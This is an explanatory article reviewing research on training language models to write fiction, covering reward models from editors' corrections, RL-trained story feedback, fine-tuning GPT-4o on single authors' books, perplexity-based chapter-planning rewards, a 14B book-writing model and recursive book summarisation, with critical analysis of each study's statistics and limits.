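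This test didn't include revisions by people, but the earlier LAMP study did, and professional editors clearly beat the models. The models' revisions had an average rank of 1.99 whether a writer had marked the faults or the model had found them itself, which suggests that the main weakness was in writing the replacement. The models were good at simplifying purple prose and worst at adding specific detail, where they tended to supply more atmosphere instead. In one paragraph, a noise at night annoys a woman and then calms her. The human editor added that the noise meant somebody else was awake too, while the model added that the thumping was hypnotic and put her in a trance.

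### A model that gives feedback on stories

An editor's comment can address a whole plot, which a corrected phrase rarely does. Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to write such comments for human authors. (Ye and Benton use criticism differently, to help train a model that writes stories.)

They started with 1,920 comments that language models had written about short stories. In an earlier study, people had rated each comment on several questions, and Stahl and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of three:

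- **Priority:** does the comment identify the story's biggest problem?
- **Specificity:** is it valid and specific to this story?
- **Actionability:** would following it make the story better?

The reward was the average of the three scores. For each story, the model in training wrote eight sets of comments, and reinforcement learning made those that scored above the average of the eight more likely. The method doesn't need examples of ideal feedback or of stories that authors have revised.

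Five native English speakers with writing or editing experience then rated 600 sets of comments on a scale of 1 to 5. All three versions of Google's Gemma in the table have 9 billion parameters.

| Model | Priority | Specificity | Actionability | Constructive overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma before this training | 4.23 | 4.81 | 3.70 | 3.55 |
| Gemma trained on all three rewards | 4.24 | 4.85 | 3.96 | 3.69 |
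| Gemma trained on actionability alone | 4.45 | 4.90 | 4.11 | 4.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.61 | 4.40 | 3.59 | 3.19 |

The version trained on actionability alone did best on everything, including priority, which it had not been directly rewarded for. The priority reward model may have been too inaccurate to help, since its scores correlated only 0.54 with people's ratings. The raters also agreed only modestly with one another (a coefficient of 0.31), which makes the smaller differences in the table less certain.

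A more serious problem is that the reward has no separate check on whether a criticism is true. The question about specificity mentions validity, but a single score for both can't distinguish a precise but mistaken comment from a precise and correct one. In the paper's opening example, a five-sentence story, a couple find a stray dog, advertise for its owner, never find one and keep the dog. An ordinary model complains that it is unclear why they would advertise if they were going to keep it. This complaint is mistaken, because they keep the dog only after failing to find its owner. Yet Stahl and colleagues criticise the comment for missing the main problem and giving no clear instructions, not for being wrong.

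The researchers acknowledge that the reward doesn't account for whether a comment is valid, and argue that bad feedback was rare. Only 7.5% of the trained model's comments received one of the two lowest marks overall, compared with 14.6% for the untrained Gemma and 29.9% for Gemini. But a rater can find a comment constructive without checking it against the story. Checking was also easy here, because the stories averaged between 62 and 735 words. With a novel, it would take hours to refute a false claim that the book never explains why a character left home. Nobody revised a story by following the comments, so the study measured only whether the advice looked useful to raters.

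### Faults removed and content added

Removing every cliché from a paragraph may still leave it without substance. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that edits to single paragraphs may miss problems of structure or theme that appear only in longer pieces. Their data support this concern. Of the editors' corrections, 74% replaced wording, 18% cut it and only 8% added a substantial amount. The amount of editing was also weakly related to the paragraph's original score (correlation −0.31), so it accounts for about a tenth of the variation in perceived quality. Some of the rest is noise, but some probably reflects weaknesses that the editors noticed and couldn't fix by changing phrases.

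Results on longer texts are consistent with this. The reward model trained on editors' corrections did no better than chance on Xia and colleagues' 3,000-word stories.

*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* also tried to separate the effect of content from that of polish. Language models wrote paragraphs from short prompts of about 30 words and from detailed prompts of 150 to 200 words, often more than half the length of the finished paragraph. With short prompts, the models' median scores ranged from 4.8 to 6.6, against 8.9 for award-winning authors. With detailed prompts, the newest models reached about 7.0, so the added content helped. But writing students given the same details scored 8.6, so content didn't explain the whole gap. All these scores come from a reward model that the researchers had retrained by giving paragraphs from award-winning authors a 10 and published paragraphs by writing students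 a 7.5. Some of the authors in the test were also in the training data. The gap between people and models is therefore partly built into the scoring, and the improvement from detailed prompts is more informative.

There is also evidence that editing can add content. Of the corrections that weren't deletions, about 30% changed the meaning, although the line between changing and preserving it was blurry. In one example, a model wrote about a father and daughter who regularly eat at the same Japanese restaurant, with a hum of conversation and a clinking of chopsticks. The editor cut the sounds and added that the two had been coming for two years, since the mother died, which gives the scene a history and the reader a reason to continue. In another case, an editor replaced vague "unsaid words" with a specific secret that a woman was keeping from other people about her boyfriend.

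A model can learn from such pairs that a specific fact is better than a vague mood. Learning which fact to invent is much harder, because the dead mother suits this restaurant but would be absurd as a general remedy. Other kinds of training data may teach more of this. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports that experts preferred AI imitations to human ones in 62% of cases after the models were fine-tuned on authors' complete works. *Aligning Autoresearch* derives its reward from the differences between expert writing and a model's own attempts, so the better text doesn't have to begin as a machine's draft. It reports large gains, including on story continuation, but also that the learned criteria don't yet fully capture expert quality.

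An added fact also has consequences outside its paragraph. If the mother died two years ago, her absence should affect how the father behaves at Christmas in chapter 12. A collection of separate 200-word paragraphs contains no examples of an author carrying such a change through a book.

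## Training a model on one author's books

An author's books record thousands of decisions about what to invent and how to word it, and a model can learn from these decisions without anyone grading or correcting its drafts. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) tested how well this works. Trained writers and language models imitated the same well-known authors, and readers chose between the imitations without knowing who had written them. A March 2026 revision updated the results with a larger group of lay readers. A companion paper by Chakrabarty and Dhillon (January 2026) covers the same experiment and adds interviews with the writers.

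### Fifty authors and their imitators

Five doctoral students in English literature helped choose 50 authors with distinctive voices, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Ernest Hemingway. They also prepared a brief for each author, with 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and detailed notes on the content of another passage. The task was to write that other passage in the author's style, in up to 450 words.

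Twenty-eight writers produced the human imitations. Nearly all of them had or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the main American degree in creative writing. They chose whom to imitate and earned $75 per passage. Three writers imitated each author, which produced 150 passages. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote imitations from the same briefs.

For 30 of the authors, all of them living, the researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the author's books:

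1. They bought the books as e-books and divided the text into passages of 250 to 650 words that made sense on their own.
2. GPT-4o described what happens in each passage, who appears in it and whether the narration is in the first or third person.
3. Each description became a request for a passage with that content in the author's style, and the author's real passage became the answer.
4. The copy of GPT-4o then trained on these pairs by next-word prediction.

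Fine-tuning a model on one author's books needs no judges or reward model. The researchers left the test passage out of the training data. In the test, the fine-tuned model received only the content notes and the author's name, without the 20 samples or the description of style.

### What readers chose

The 28 writers also served as expert judges, though never of their own work. The lay judges were 516 college-educated people in the United States and Britain. For quality, judges saw one human and one machine passage and chose the better-written one. For style, they also saw the original and chose the imitation closer to it. The table shows how often they chose the machine's passage.

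| Machine writer | Quality: experts | Quality: lay readers | Style: experts | Style: lay readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted | 19.3% | 50.3% | 16.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 19.3% | 62.1% | 32.0% | 52.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 43.3% | 59.7% | 38.0% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 57.8% | 69.9% | 74.1% | 80.3% |

Fine-tuning reversed the experts' preference on both questions. The Brazilian magazine Revista Bula reported that the quality results rose from 19.3% to 57.8% among experts and from 62.1% to 69.9% among lay readers. These numbers match the paper, but they apply only to GPT-4o. Prompted Claude did much better with experts than prompted GPT-4o, and its 95% confidence interval of 33% to 54% includes an even split with the human writers. The researchers couldn't fine-tune Claude because GPT-4o was the only one of the three models available for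 customers to fine-tune at the time.

The paper's summary gives odds ratios, which make the preferences look stronger. Experts judging style chose the machine's passage 74% of the time, or 2.86 times as often as the human passage, but the summary reports this as an odds ratio of 8.16. That ratio divides the odds of choosing the machine by the odds of choosing the human, which squares 2.86. On quality, the odds ratio of 1.87 means they chose the machine 1.37 times as often as the human.

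The companion paper's percentages differ again, because it counts the majority verdict on each pair and uses a different lay sample of 131 people:

| Machine's share of majority verdicts on quality | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, three per pair | 17.3% | 62.2% |
| Lay readers, five per pair | 56.0% | 68.9% |

Majority voting tends to widen a margin because a pair of passages that splits the experts two to one counts as much as a unanimous one. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found no significant difference between the preferences of experts and lay readers after fine-tuning, but a difference did appear with 516 lay readers, who favoured the machine by a wider margin than the experts did. The larger sample is more reliable here, so fine-tuning produced passages that both groups preferred but did not make their tastes the same.

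The results also depend on few machine passages, because each fine-tuned model contributed only one. The researchers paired that passage with all three human imitations of the same author, so an unusually good or bad one affected every verdict for that author. The confidence intervals don't fully account for this. The prompted and fine-tuned results also aren't perfectly comparable, because the prompted results cover all 50 authors and the fine-tuned results cover only 30.

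### How experts and lay readers judged

Both groups had to explain their choices. Lay readers mostly praised passages that flowed well or were easy to follow, and they called writing "moving" or "powerful" without saying what made it so. Experts wrote longer explanations, averaging 126 words compared with 79 for lay readers, and more often pointed to particular lines. They discussed the narrator's perspective, the characters' motives and whether an image suited the scene.

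Expert and lay readers could reach opposite verdicts. One pair of passages imitated Tony Tulathimutte, whose character agonises over an email telling everyone he is gay and gets mostly heart emojis in reply. An expert preferred the fine-tuned model's version for its "idiosyncratic narrative voice", which was full of internet slang. A lay reader had to reread that version and preferred the simpler human one. Another lay reader complained that an imitation of David Foster Wallace had unbearably long sentences, which Wallace is known for.

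Experts also agreed with one another much more than lay readers did. Their kappa on quality was 0.41 for the prompted passages and 0.67 for the fine-tuned ones, compared with 0.08 and 0.12 for lay readers. Experts working separately sometimes picked out the same fault. For example, two objected to a prompted model's comparison of the weeks after the email to an overcooked noodle.

Across the three prompted models, lay readers still preferred the machine's passages about 57% of the time on average, while experts did so only 27% of the time. A reward model trained on enough lay votes would learn this preference and push a writing model towards prose that experts had rejected. Haste may explain some of the gap. The researchers removed careless clicking by excluding anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, but two passages of 450 words take several minutes to read properly.

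The wording of the question may have narrowed the difference between the groups. Judges were asked to consider coherence, fluency and effectiveness, with fluency defined as natural and smooth writing. A judge who followed these instructions closely would have had little reason to reward a difficult or strange passage.

### What changed in the prose

The imitations of Han Kang's *The White Book* show the change. A young woman gives birth alone in winter, and the baby soon dies. The prompted GPT-4o version compares the child's brief life to "a candle flickering in a relentless wind". In the fine-tuned version, the mother fills the biggest rice bowl with water and boils it on the gas burner to sterilise the scissors. This version names her fear only once and mostly describes what she does.

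In an imitation of George Saunders, a man who has killed one premier considers killing the next. In the fine-tuned model's version, he eats Lorna Doones, a brand of shortbread, and listens to traffic reports while he justifies the plan to God. One expert preferred this version partly because the biscuits suggested the man's age and conflicted morality. The editors in the LAMP study added this kind of concrete detail to machine prose by hand.

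Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the reversal to the loss of recognisable AI habits, especially clichés. To measure clichés, they had a Claude model list them in each passage and kept only those that two of the researchers independently confirmed. They also ran two commercial AI detectors. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% (one in 30) of the fine-tuned ones. GPTZero flagged 91% of the prompted passages and none of the fine-tuned ones. Neither detector flagged a human passage.

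Experts were less likely to choose passages with higher Pangram scores, but only before fine-tuning. This adds little to the finding that they disliked the prompted passages, because Pangram gave nearly every human passage a score close to 0 and nearly every prompted passage a score close to 1. The paper's two estimates for quality are almost identical, at −2.01 for the score and −2.02 for machine authorship. After fine-tuning, only one machine passage had a high score, so there was little to compare.

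Before fine-tuning, clichés accounted for 16.4% of the link between the Pangram score and the experts' choices, and all three measured style features together accounted for about 25%. That leaves most of the experts' dislike unexplained. Some of it may have come from recognising the text as AI-written. The judges didn't know who had written what, but several of the writers said they usually recognised AI prose, and one said, "you want to always be picking the person". Fine-tuning would have removed that disadvantage even if it hadn't improved the prose.

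The researchers also regenerated any passage from the fine-tuned model that left out required content or repeated the author's own sentences, then had GPT-4o correct grammar, awkward constructions and logical inconsistencies. The human writers had no such editor, and one of their published passages still contains the misspelling "fanatasizing". This cleanup can't explain the rice bowl or the biscuits, but it may have decided some close comparisons, especially since the question mentioned fluency.

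### What the books taught

Experts preferred the human writers to models prompted with instructions, a description of the style and 20 examples, but training on the books changed that. The brief for Ottessa Moshfegh, for example, describes her characters as amoral, frank and bleakly funny. A writer can aim for that effect but still has to work out which sentences will produce it. A finished book contains hundreds of examples of such sentences, and fine-tuning used 583 times as many tokens as prompting on average. Spangher and colleagues found that models struggled to put criteria such as "comic voice" into words, which also suggests that style is hard to convey through description.

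More books didn't lead to better imitations, however. Fine-tuning used 22 books by Haruki Murakami and two by Tulathimutte, but across the 30 authors the amount of text had almost no relation to how often readers preferred the model's writing. Perhaps two books are enough to learn a voice. But GPT-4o had probably been trained on these authors' books, or on a good deal of writing about them, in its first phase of training, so fine-tuning may have mainly removed the assistant's polite manner and let the model use what it had already learned.

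One way to separate these explanations is to fine-tune a model on one novelist's books and ask it to imitate another. If it did nearly as well as a model trained on the second novelist's books, the benefit would come from literary prose in general. Imitating an unpublished author would be a harder test, since the model couldn't have seen that author's work in its original training. The researchers ran neither test. The large gain in style suggests that the models learned or recovered something specific to each author, because generally better prose wouldn't necessarily sound like Han Kang.

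This kind of feedback is also cheap. The computing cost ranged from $25 to $276 per author, with a median of $81, including $3 to generate 100,000 words. The experts earned $75 for ten quality comparisons, so $81 would have paid for about eleven. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that a human writer would charge $25,000 for a 100,000-word manuscript. The computing cost leaves out the work of planning, joining and editing passages to make a publishable book, so this comparison understates the cost of producing a book with the model.

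Suitable books are limited in number, and the law also limits their use for training. The researchers bought their copies and don't plan to release the models. They argue that American copyright law should not let anyone use an author's books without permission to train a model that imitates that author.

### Telling the writers

A few weeks after the judging, 21 of the writers gave hour-long video interviews. Before the interview, each received 15 pairs of passages with the judges' reasons. In ten pairs, a judge had preferred a machine's passage to the writer's own. In the other five, the writer had preferred a machine's passage to a colleague's. The selection left out every pair in which the human's passage had won, which probably made the results seem worse to the writers than they were.

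Many of the writers were shaken. One called the discovery "deeply distressing", and another, who had felt confident about her imitation of Roxane Gay, began to doubt her own grasp of language. A third had not expected a machine to understand irony or be funny. Some responded that the value of writing lies in the process, as a way of seeing or thinking. Readers can't judge that process from a finished passage, and a reward can't measure it.

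Their comments on how they judged are more useful for training. One writer admitted looking mainly for readability and worried about having chosen the easier passage over the more unusual one. Another said that first impressions dominate when a passage is short and has no context, which favours polish. If that is common, even experts may reward smoothness more when voting on excerpts than they would when judging a whole book.

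One writer questioned whether expert taste is independent, and saw the same push towards uniformity in American writing programmes as in AI. Of the 28 expert judges, 27 came from such programmes, so their high agreement may partly reflect what those programmes teach. Another writer, who had praised the grammar and structure of a machine's passage, pointed out that a model trained on an author's work would naturally pick up such patterns. By that reasoning, the author deserves some of the credit for the machine's success.

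### The limits of a 450-word imitation

Imitating Han Kang well is different from creating a voice like hers. The experiment compared the model with MFA writers who were also imitating her, and the researchers concede that these writers may not be especially good at mimicry. Han Kang's own passage was left out of the comparison because readers might have recognised it or found it online.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon reply that the task still required originality, because the writer had to choose every word, sentence and shift of perspective within the given content. They add that many authors begin by imitating others. The American novelist Benjamin Nugent, for instance, spent much of his twenties trying to write like George Saunders. But they accept that a human apprentice's slow progress filters influences into a personal voice, and that instant imitation removes this filter. Their reply shows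 that imitation takes skill, but not that a model could learn to create a new voice this way, because there are no existing books in that voice to train it on.

Even the imitations had mixed success. Readers preferred the machine's imitations of Kazuo Ishiguro 94% of the time on style but only 49% of the time on quality. As Revista Bula points out, sounding like Ishiguro and writing better were separate judgements. For Tulathimutte, the machine won only 18% of the style comparisons. These figures mainly reflect the taste of lay readers, since experts gave only nine of the 72 verdicts on each author for each question.

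Another objection is that the human writers may not have tried their hardest. One said that her time was limited and that she treated the task as paid labour. There was no formal deadline, and the researchers encouraged everyone to take as long as they needed, so her own schedule was probably what limited her. The researchers admit that $75 may not inspire anyone's best work. Low effort could have made the human passages easier to beat, but it can't easily explain the reversal, because the fine-tuned model competed against the same passages that had beaten the prompted models.

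Length is the most serious limit. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that a short excerpt isolates the voice and quality that a writer must sustain in a longer work, and that people already assemble books from machine-written passages. But they acknowledge that their results can't support conclusions about long texts. The writer who was surprised by the machine's irony likewise called it competent "on a line level" but noted that she hadn't read a novel by it.

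A 90,000-word novel would contain 200 such passages, and each has to follow from the others. The fine-tuning couldn't teach a model to connect passages this way, because the researchers had deliberately cut the books into pieces that made sense alone. To learn this from books, a model would have to train on novels with their chapters kept together.

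## Teaching a model to write whole novels

Two recent projects trained models on novels with their chapters in order. Neither team paid anyone to grade the models' drafts during training, because the published book served as the correct answer. *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (Gurung and Lapata, 2025) rewarded a model for plans that made an author's real next chapter easier to predict. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to turn a short request into a plan for a book and then write the book. The second paper comes from Pageshift Entertainment, a company that develops models for writing fiction.

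### Guessing the author's next chapter

Gurung and Lapata, at the University of Edinburgh, bought 30 novels published in or after 2024, recent enough that their models had probably not seen them. The books averaged 139,000 tokens, or roughly 100,000 words. A whole novel is too long for one exercise, so they made each chapter a separate exercise. They got 1,004 training exercises from 22 of the books and kept four others for the final test.

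In each exercise, the model receives the kind of notes an author might keep:

- a sketch of the whole story
- a summary of the chapters so far
- descriptions of the three main characters
- the full text of the previous chapter
- a synopsis of the next chapter, about 7% of the chapter's length on average

The synopsis gives the main events but not how the author tells them. For a chapter of Liz Moore's *The God of the Woods*, it mentions that Peter tells Carl his son is missing. In the book, Carl hears a voice on the telephone and finds it is Peter himself, whom he nods to but has hardly ever spoken to. A model has to work out details such as the distance between the two men.

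The method uses two copies of Qwen 2.5, a small model with 7 billion parameters. One copy, the planner, reasons about the notes and then produces a detailed plan for the chapter. Training changes only the planner. During training, the other copy computes the probability of the author's real chapter, once with the plan and once without it. After training, that copy writes the chapter from the notes and the plan.

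### The reward

The measurement uses perplexity, which shows how surprising a text is to a model per token. For a chapter of n tokens,

perplexity = P(chapter)^(−1/n)

If the model gave every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Lower numbers mean better prediction. The plan's value is the percentage by which it lowers the perplexity of the author's chapter:

improvement = (1 − perplexity with the plan / perplexity without it) × 100

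The reward rises in steps. A plan earns nothing if the improvement is below 0.05%, 0.5 if it is below 1%, 0.9 if it is below 2%, and 1 from there up. Suppose the chapter about the telephone call has a perplexity of 20 without a plan (the plans and numbers here are invented):

| Plan | Perplexity with the plan | Improvement | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carl ignores the call and goes fishing | 20.2 | −1% | 0 |
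| Carl is worried and wants to help | 19.9 | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| Carl is alarmed that Peter, who never calls, is calling him | 19.5 | 2.5% | 1 |

These percentages apply to every token, so their effect compounds over a chapter. For a chapter of 2,500 tokens, about the average in this dataset, a 1% improvement makes the author's exact text about 80 billion times as probable.

For each chapter, the planner writes 16 plans, and reinforcement learning favours those with higher rewards. In preliminary tests before training, the plans did not help predict the real chapter, raising its perplexity by 0.06% on average. After training, they lowered perplexity on the four unseen books. The average reduction ranged from 0.60% for historical fiction to 1.68% for science fiction.

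### What the judges preferred

Gurung and Lapata recruited judges who worked in creative writing to test whether better predictions led to chapters that were better to read. For each comparison, one judge read the notes and two versions of the next chapter, typically about 1,500 words each, and chose between them. This took half an hour on average. The researchers took five chapters from each of the four test books, so each pair of systems was compared 20 times. The table shows the overall preferences.

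| The trained planner against | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model writing without a plan | 13 | 3 | 4 |
| The same model with an untrained planner | 11 | 3 | 6 |
| A copy fine-tuned directly on the chapters | 18 | 0 | 2 |

The paper leaves out the ties and reports the first two results as preferences of 76.5% and 64.7%. The second row tests the reward most directly, because both systems write plans but only one has had the training. Tossing a coin 17 times would produce a split at least as uneven as 11 to 6 about a third of the time, so this result is weak evidence that the training helped. A split at least as uneven as the first row's 13 to 4 would occur only about one time in twenty, but some of that advantage could come from having any plan at all.

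The answers to narrower questions are also odd, because one would expect a plan to help most with plot. Against the version without a plan, the trained planner won 13 of 16 decided comparisons on creativity and 12 of 15 on language, but only 9 of 17 on plot and 7 of 15 on characters. The judges may have been inconsistent. On a separate set of chapters with three judges each, their agreement was 0.21 for overall quality and 0.06 for language.

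A comparison across systems gives somewhat better evidence that the reward loosely follows human preference. In 60 of the judgements, the more a plan had improved the prediction of the real chapter, the more the judge tended to prefer the chapter written from it (a rank correlation of 0.33).

All of these comparisons are between small models. In early trials, judges preferred the authors' real chapters almost every time, so the researchers stopped including those chapters.

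The directly fine-tuned copy repeated itself so badly that the researchers had to cut its chapters short automatically, and it still lost to every other version. Fine-tuning on as few as two books had been enough for copies of GPT-4o to learn to imitate single authors, but GPT-4o is a far stronger model and only had to write 450 words.

### Good writing or likely writing

This reward partly avoids next-word prediction's bias towards likely text over good text, because it compares the real chapter's perplexity with and without the plan. A stock phrase that the model could already predict without the plan adds almost nothing to the reward. A plan scores highest when it makes the author's surprising choices easier to predict. The reward is also harder to exploit than a reward model, because padding or metaphor in a plan can't change a chapter that is already in print.

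The planner gets credit only for finding this author's choices. Moore could have had Carl hear the news from a neighbour, and that chapter might have been just as good, but a plan for it would probably have scored zero.

This rewards the planner for being cautious. Suppose it proposes a bold plot turn that matches the author's chapter one time in ten. The bold plan earns 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, so it averages 0.1. A safe plan that improves the prediction by only 0.1% every time earns 0.5. Training will favour the safe plan even if the bold one would usually lead to a better chapter.

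The planner does seem to have become cautious. Before training, 61% of the three-word sequences in its reasoning were absent from the notes it had received, and afterwards only 30% were. Most of the trained planner's text therefore repeats what it has just read, although the finished chapters contained as many new sequences as before. The repetition can still be useful, because the notes and previous chapter run to several thousand words and the planner has to pick out the facts that matter now. Picking out facts helps a story stay consistent, but it doesn't show that the planner learned to invent anything.

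Literary quality enters the method only through the choice of books. The researchers selected theirs partly for popularity and critical acclaim, then treated every chapter as a perfect answer, including any dull ones. Gurung and Lapata call the reward a proxy, and so does *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025), which reuses the task. On this evidence, the method rewards what acclaimed novelists are likely to do next. That is a better target than what writers in general are likely to do, but a model gets no credit for doing something better than the original.

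### Taking 6,000 novels apart

Zierstek and colleagues returned to direct imitation, with far more books. They took about 6,000 from Project Gutenberg, a free library of works that are mostly out of copyright, starting with the 300 most downloaded. Versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 then worked through each book from the bottom up:

1. **Scenes.** The model divides each chapter into scenes and summarises each in short bullet points. It also scores each scene from 0 to 100 on seven features, including action, dialogue, exposition and pacing, because a plot summary tends to lose them.
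2. **Chapters.** It combines the scene summaries into a chapter summary, with notes on the characters and the style of the prose.
3. **The book.** It combines the chapter summaries into a plan of the whole book, covering the main storylines, the characters' roles, the rules of the fictional world and about 35 points on style. It also writes a short preview like the text on a back cover.
4. **The request.** It writes the message a user might have sent to get this book. The researchers vary the length and tone of these messages and add some spelling mistakes, since real users make them.

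Training reverses the order. Each example starts with the request and continues with the preview, the book plan and the first chapter. Each later chapter follows, with its plan and full text. The model learns to predict everything after the request, one token at a time.

An average example is about 107,000 tokens long. Unlike the separate passages used to imitate single authors, it preserves the links between chapters, so it can include both a promise in chapter 3 and its consequences in chapter 20. Planning material makes up 39% of the dataset's text. Human authors wrote the finished chapters, but the model also learns to produce a lot of planning text written by another AI model.

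Using old books allowed Pageshift to publish its dataset and model. Gurung and Lapata could release neither because they had used copyrighted novels.

### Whether honesty training harms fiction

Pageshift started from Ministral 3 14B Base, a 14-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral. A base model has had no post-training. Zierstek and colleagues chose one because they believe assistant training conflicts with writing fiction.

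They argue that companies train assistants to be truthful, direct and helpful, while novels depend on narrators who lie, characters who manipulate each other and information that the author holds back for 200 pages. Even when an assistant agrees to write these things, its training may lead it to explain what should stay ambiguous, make a character confess too early or add a moral. A base model has fewer such habits to undo.

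The strictest form of this argument confuses the author with the characters. A novelist who writes a convincing liar isn't lying to anyone, and a model could learn to be honest with users while inventing stories for them. The version about habits is more plausible because it fits the unnecessary exposition that editors corrected in the LAMP study. But a habit of explaining could also come from raters who reward clarity, or from the narrowing that preference training causes, and neither has much to do with honesty. The copies of GPT-4o that imitated single authors also suggest that training on books can override an assistant's habits, at least in 450-word passages.

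A direct test would be to train a base model and the assistant made from it on the same 6,000 books and compare the results. Zierstek and colleagues report no such comparison. They suspect that even their base model had seen some assistant-style data. After training on novels, it still solved about half of a standard set of school arithmetic problems, and it sometimes put real historical figures into historical novels that didn't need them. Both behaviors suggest this, but a model might also learn either one from ordinary text.

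### A win over GPT-5.5 and Claude, judged by a program

According to the paper's summary, the model can outperform OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on writing quality. No human reader judged that comparison, which covers only the opening of a first chapter.

Pageshift wrote 360 requests for books, two thirds of them for original fiction and the rest for fan fiction, which uses characters and settings from existing works. Google's Gemma 4 read at most the first 12 paragraphs of each book's first chapter and listed features such as characters' goals, obstacles and unanswered questions. A program then applied fixed rules to these lists to pass or fail the chapter on seven tests, two of which also used the book's preview. Zierstek and colleagues think AI judges can't reliably tell good writing from bad, so they used the AI model only to find features and drew the tests from theories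 of narrative.

The table shows how often each model passed. The last column gives the best result among three models that anyone can download: DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6.

| Test | Pageshift | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Best downloadable rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The setup becomes a live problem | 34.4% | 18.9% | 22.8% | 43.7% (DeepSeek) |
| The same goal stays active | 31.4% | 18.6% | 37.8% | 44.0% (Kimi) |
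| A blocked goal triggers a response | 74.0% | 25.3% | 51.4% | 63.8% (Kimi) |
| The mystery remains unresolved | 32.3% | 7.2% | 6.4% | 15.9% (DeepSeek) |
| The initial situation is clear | 80.3% | 78.6% | 86.9% | 94.2% (DeepSeek) |
| The viewpoint stays under control | 88.5% | 86.9% | 91.7% | 93.1% (GLM) |
| Exposition answers a local need | 15.8% | 4.2% | 3.6% | 14.2% (Kimi) |

Pageshift's model beat GPT-5.5 on all seven tests and Claude on four. The summary leaves out the downloadable models, which came first on four of the seven. Pageshift's model passed an average of 51% of the time across the tests, and DeepSeek's passed 49%. That is a good result for a model with 14 billion parameters, but a much smaller lead than the comparison with GPT-5.5 suggests.

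Zierstek and colleagues think their results support their view of assistant training, because their model did best where a story has to delay answers and ration information. The mystery test fits this view, since every rival scored below 16%. The other two wins fit it less well. General-purpose models ranged from 25% to 64% on blocked goals, a much wider spread than the gap between the best of them and Pageshift's model. On exposition, Kimi was less than two points behind.

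The rules behind the tests are also narrower than their names:

- **Mystery.** A chapter passes if it raises a central question and a follow-up question appears within the next two paragraphs. If someone wonders who sent a letter and then why it has no signature, the chapter passes, even if paragraph 13 answers both questions. A chapter that shows a locked room and says nothing more about it for ten pages would fail.
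- **Exposition.** The information has to come in dialogue, in the same paragraph as the need for it or the next one. A first chapter without dialogue can't pass, however well the narrator handles the background.

Passing may still correlate with good writing, but nobody has shown that it does. Pageshift had thousands of human-written first chapters in its dataset but reports no scores for them. If admired novels passed the mystery test only 10% of the time, a score of 32% would mean something different than if they usually passed.

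Pageshift was also testing its own product, and it wrote the requests, chose the tests and set the rules. The paper doesn't report what instructions the rival models received. If they wrote their chapters straight from the request while Pageshift's model planned first, the planning alone could explain some of the gap. Because the model and the dataset are public, other researchers could repeat the comparison with human readers.

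### Losing the plan

The researchers are much more critical of their model's performance beyond the opening. They rated how well each stage of writing followed the one before it from 1 to 7, then converted the ratings to percentages. For original fiction, the previews scored 93.7% for following the user's request, but the book plans scored 54.2% for following the preview, and the first chapters scored 39.2% for following the book plan. For fan fiction, the last two scores were 28.1% and 31.1%.

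These losses can give users a different book from the one they requested. One test request is for a comic mystery at a museum gala, in which an insurance adjuster solves the theft of an exhibit but leaves a larger fraud unresolved. The preview will probably mention the fraud, but if the book plan then omits it, later chapters are unlikely to bring it back.

The chapters also drifted from their own, more detailed plans. Chapter 1 scored 73.1% for following its plan and chapter 2 scored 65.4%. Later scores fluctuated between 37% and 66% and trended downward. Zierstek and colleagues call this insufficient for reliable book-length writing. They attribute part of the first drop to the model writing chapter 1 directly after the book plan, before planning the rest. The seven tests therefore examined the part of the book where the model follows its plan best.

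The researchers also looked at the model's attention, which is how much weight it gives each earlier part of the text when choosing the next token. While writing a chapter, the model typically split that weight about evenly between the current chapter and earlier material, including the plans. The researchers conclude that it keeps using its plans throughout, but the falling scores suggest that it can give a plan plenty of weight without carrying it out.

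The most basic problem is that the model can't reliably finish a long novel. Its training examples ran to as many as 262,144 tokens, enough for a long novel and its plan, but when its own output gets long enough, it starts repeating itself and never recovers. Gurung and Lapata had suggested that a much larger dataset would help their fine-tuned model, which began repeating itself within a single chapter. Pageshift trained on about 270 times as many books, and its model gets much further before it starts repeating itself.

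## Judging a whole book

Zierstek and colleagues tested only the openings of their model's books. A reward for novels would also have to score the other 300 pages, so researchers have looked for ways to judge a book without a person reading all of it each time.

### Summaries of summaries

OpenAI faced this problem in 2021 with a different task. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained GPT-3 to summarise entire novels. They wanted practice in supervising AI on work that people can't easily check, and a person who hasn't read a novel can't say whether a summary of it is any good. They estimated that having people read the whole book for every training example would cost over 50 times as much as dividing up the work:

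1. A program cuts the book into short passages. The model summarises each one, with its summaries of earlier passages as context.
2. The program joins the summaries of neighbouring passages, typically 10 to 13 of them, and the model summarises the result.
3. This repeats until one summary covers the whole book.
4. At each level, labellers write sample summaries for fine-tuning or choose the better of two for preference training.

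Labellers compared each summary only with the text it directly summarised. Each step cut that text to between a fifth and a tenth of its length. If each step cut it to an eighth, a 100,000-word novel would become 12,500 words of summaries, then about 1,560, then about 195. A labeller choosing between two final summaries would therefore read fewer than 2,000 words.

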